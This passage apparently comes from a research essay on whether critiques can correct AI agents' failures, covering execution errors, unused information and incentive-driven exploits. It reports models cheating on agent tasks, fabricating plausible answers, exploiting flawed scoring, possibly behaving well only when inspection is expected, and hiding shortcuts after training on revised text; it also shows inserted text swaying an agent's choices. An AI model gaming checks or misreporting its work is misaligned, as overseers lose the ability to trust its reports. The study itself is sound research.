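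It is also unclear how far such behaviour is deliberate. *Why do models task game* found that models that cheat more often on agent tasks also tend to make up plausible answers more often when asked impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that does not exist. Both could come from a general tendency to produce something that looks like success. A model with that tendency might write both a sentence about honesty and a fake result because each looks right where it appears. The correlation could also have another cause, such as what each developer chose to prioritise.

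### Which of these a critique could repair

A failure to execute should be the easiest kind of failure to repair. If a model gives yellow the highest score but presses green, a critic can catch the mistake by comparing two lines of the model's own text. A short program could do this, and the critique adds no knowledge of the task. The critique must arrive before the action takes effect, because an agent can't take back a button press or, in many cases, recover a deleted file.

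Schmied and colleagues prompted the model to reread its reasoning and correct itself before it acted, but forcing it to try every button at the start worked better. Training on corrected actions should also help when a model states the right action and takes another, since a model trained to copy the UCB rule's button presses matched the rule's performance.

When a model fails to use information it has, a question may be enough to correct it. "Is that direction blocked?" prompts the model to state a relevant fact without telling it which way to go. A researcher could ask the same question before every move, including the good ones, so that the question doesn't reveal which moves are mistakes. If bad moves became rarer, the model already had the information it needed. If it then learned to generate the question itself, the improvement should carry over to new grids, whereas memorising the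 corrected moves would help only on familiar ones.

Okcu and colleagues' experiments suggest that text can easily change an agent's move. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence claiming that its second choice was correct. When the model had given its preferred move a probability below 70 per cent, it always switched to the suggested one. Even when that probability was at least 95 per cent, it switched 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases. They chose the suggestion without regard to its quality, so the result shows how much influence a critic has, which could do as much harm as good depending on whether the critic is right.

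In the medical case, Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags doubtful cases for a person to review. The same flag could prompt the model to reread the message. They did not test this, and the probe would first have to work on messages that all come from the same kind of source.

A critique is least promising when training has given the model an incentive to take the wrong action, because the model can already state the right one. *BaitBench* tested a prompt that drew attention to whether a method was valid, which is close to a critique given in advance. The prompt reduced exploitation by Claude Opus 4.6 by 5.6 percentage points, and even that effect is uncertain (p = 0.087). A critique might do more if it warned that a person would inspect the method, but the model could then learn to behave well only when it expects an inspection.

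Rogero also reports that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. The exploit may then hide a capability error. A critic can get the model to withdraw the fake solution, but the model can then honestly offer only a failed attempt or an admission that it could not do the task. Training on such revisions could teach the model to report its failures, which is valuable, but would not teach it to solve the problem.

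If later training still rewards the exploit, it will probably undo what the model learned from the revisions, so the developers would also have to correct the scoring. They would need to check the model's actions separately from its explanations, since training on revised text could teach the model to stop admitting to a shortcut while still taking it.
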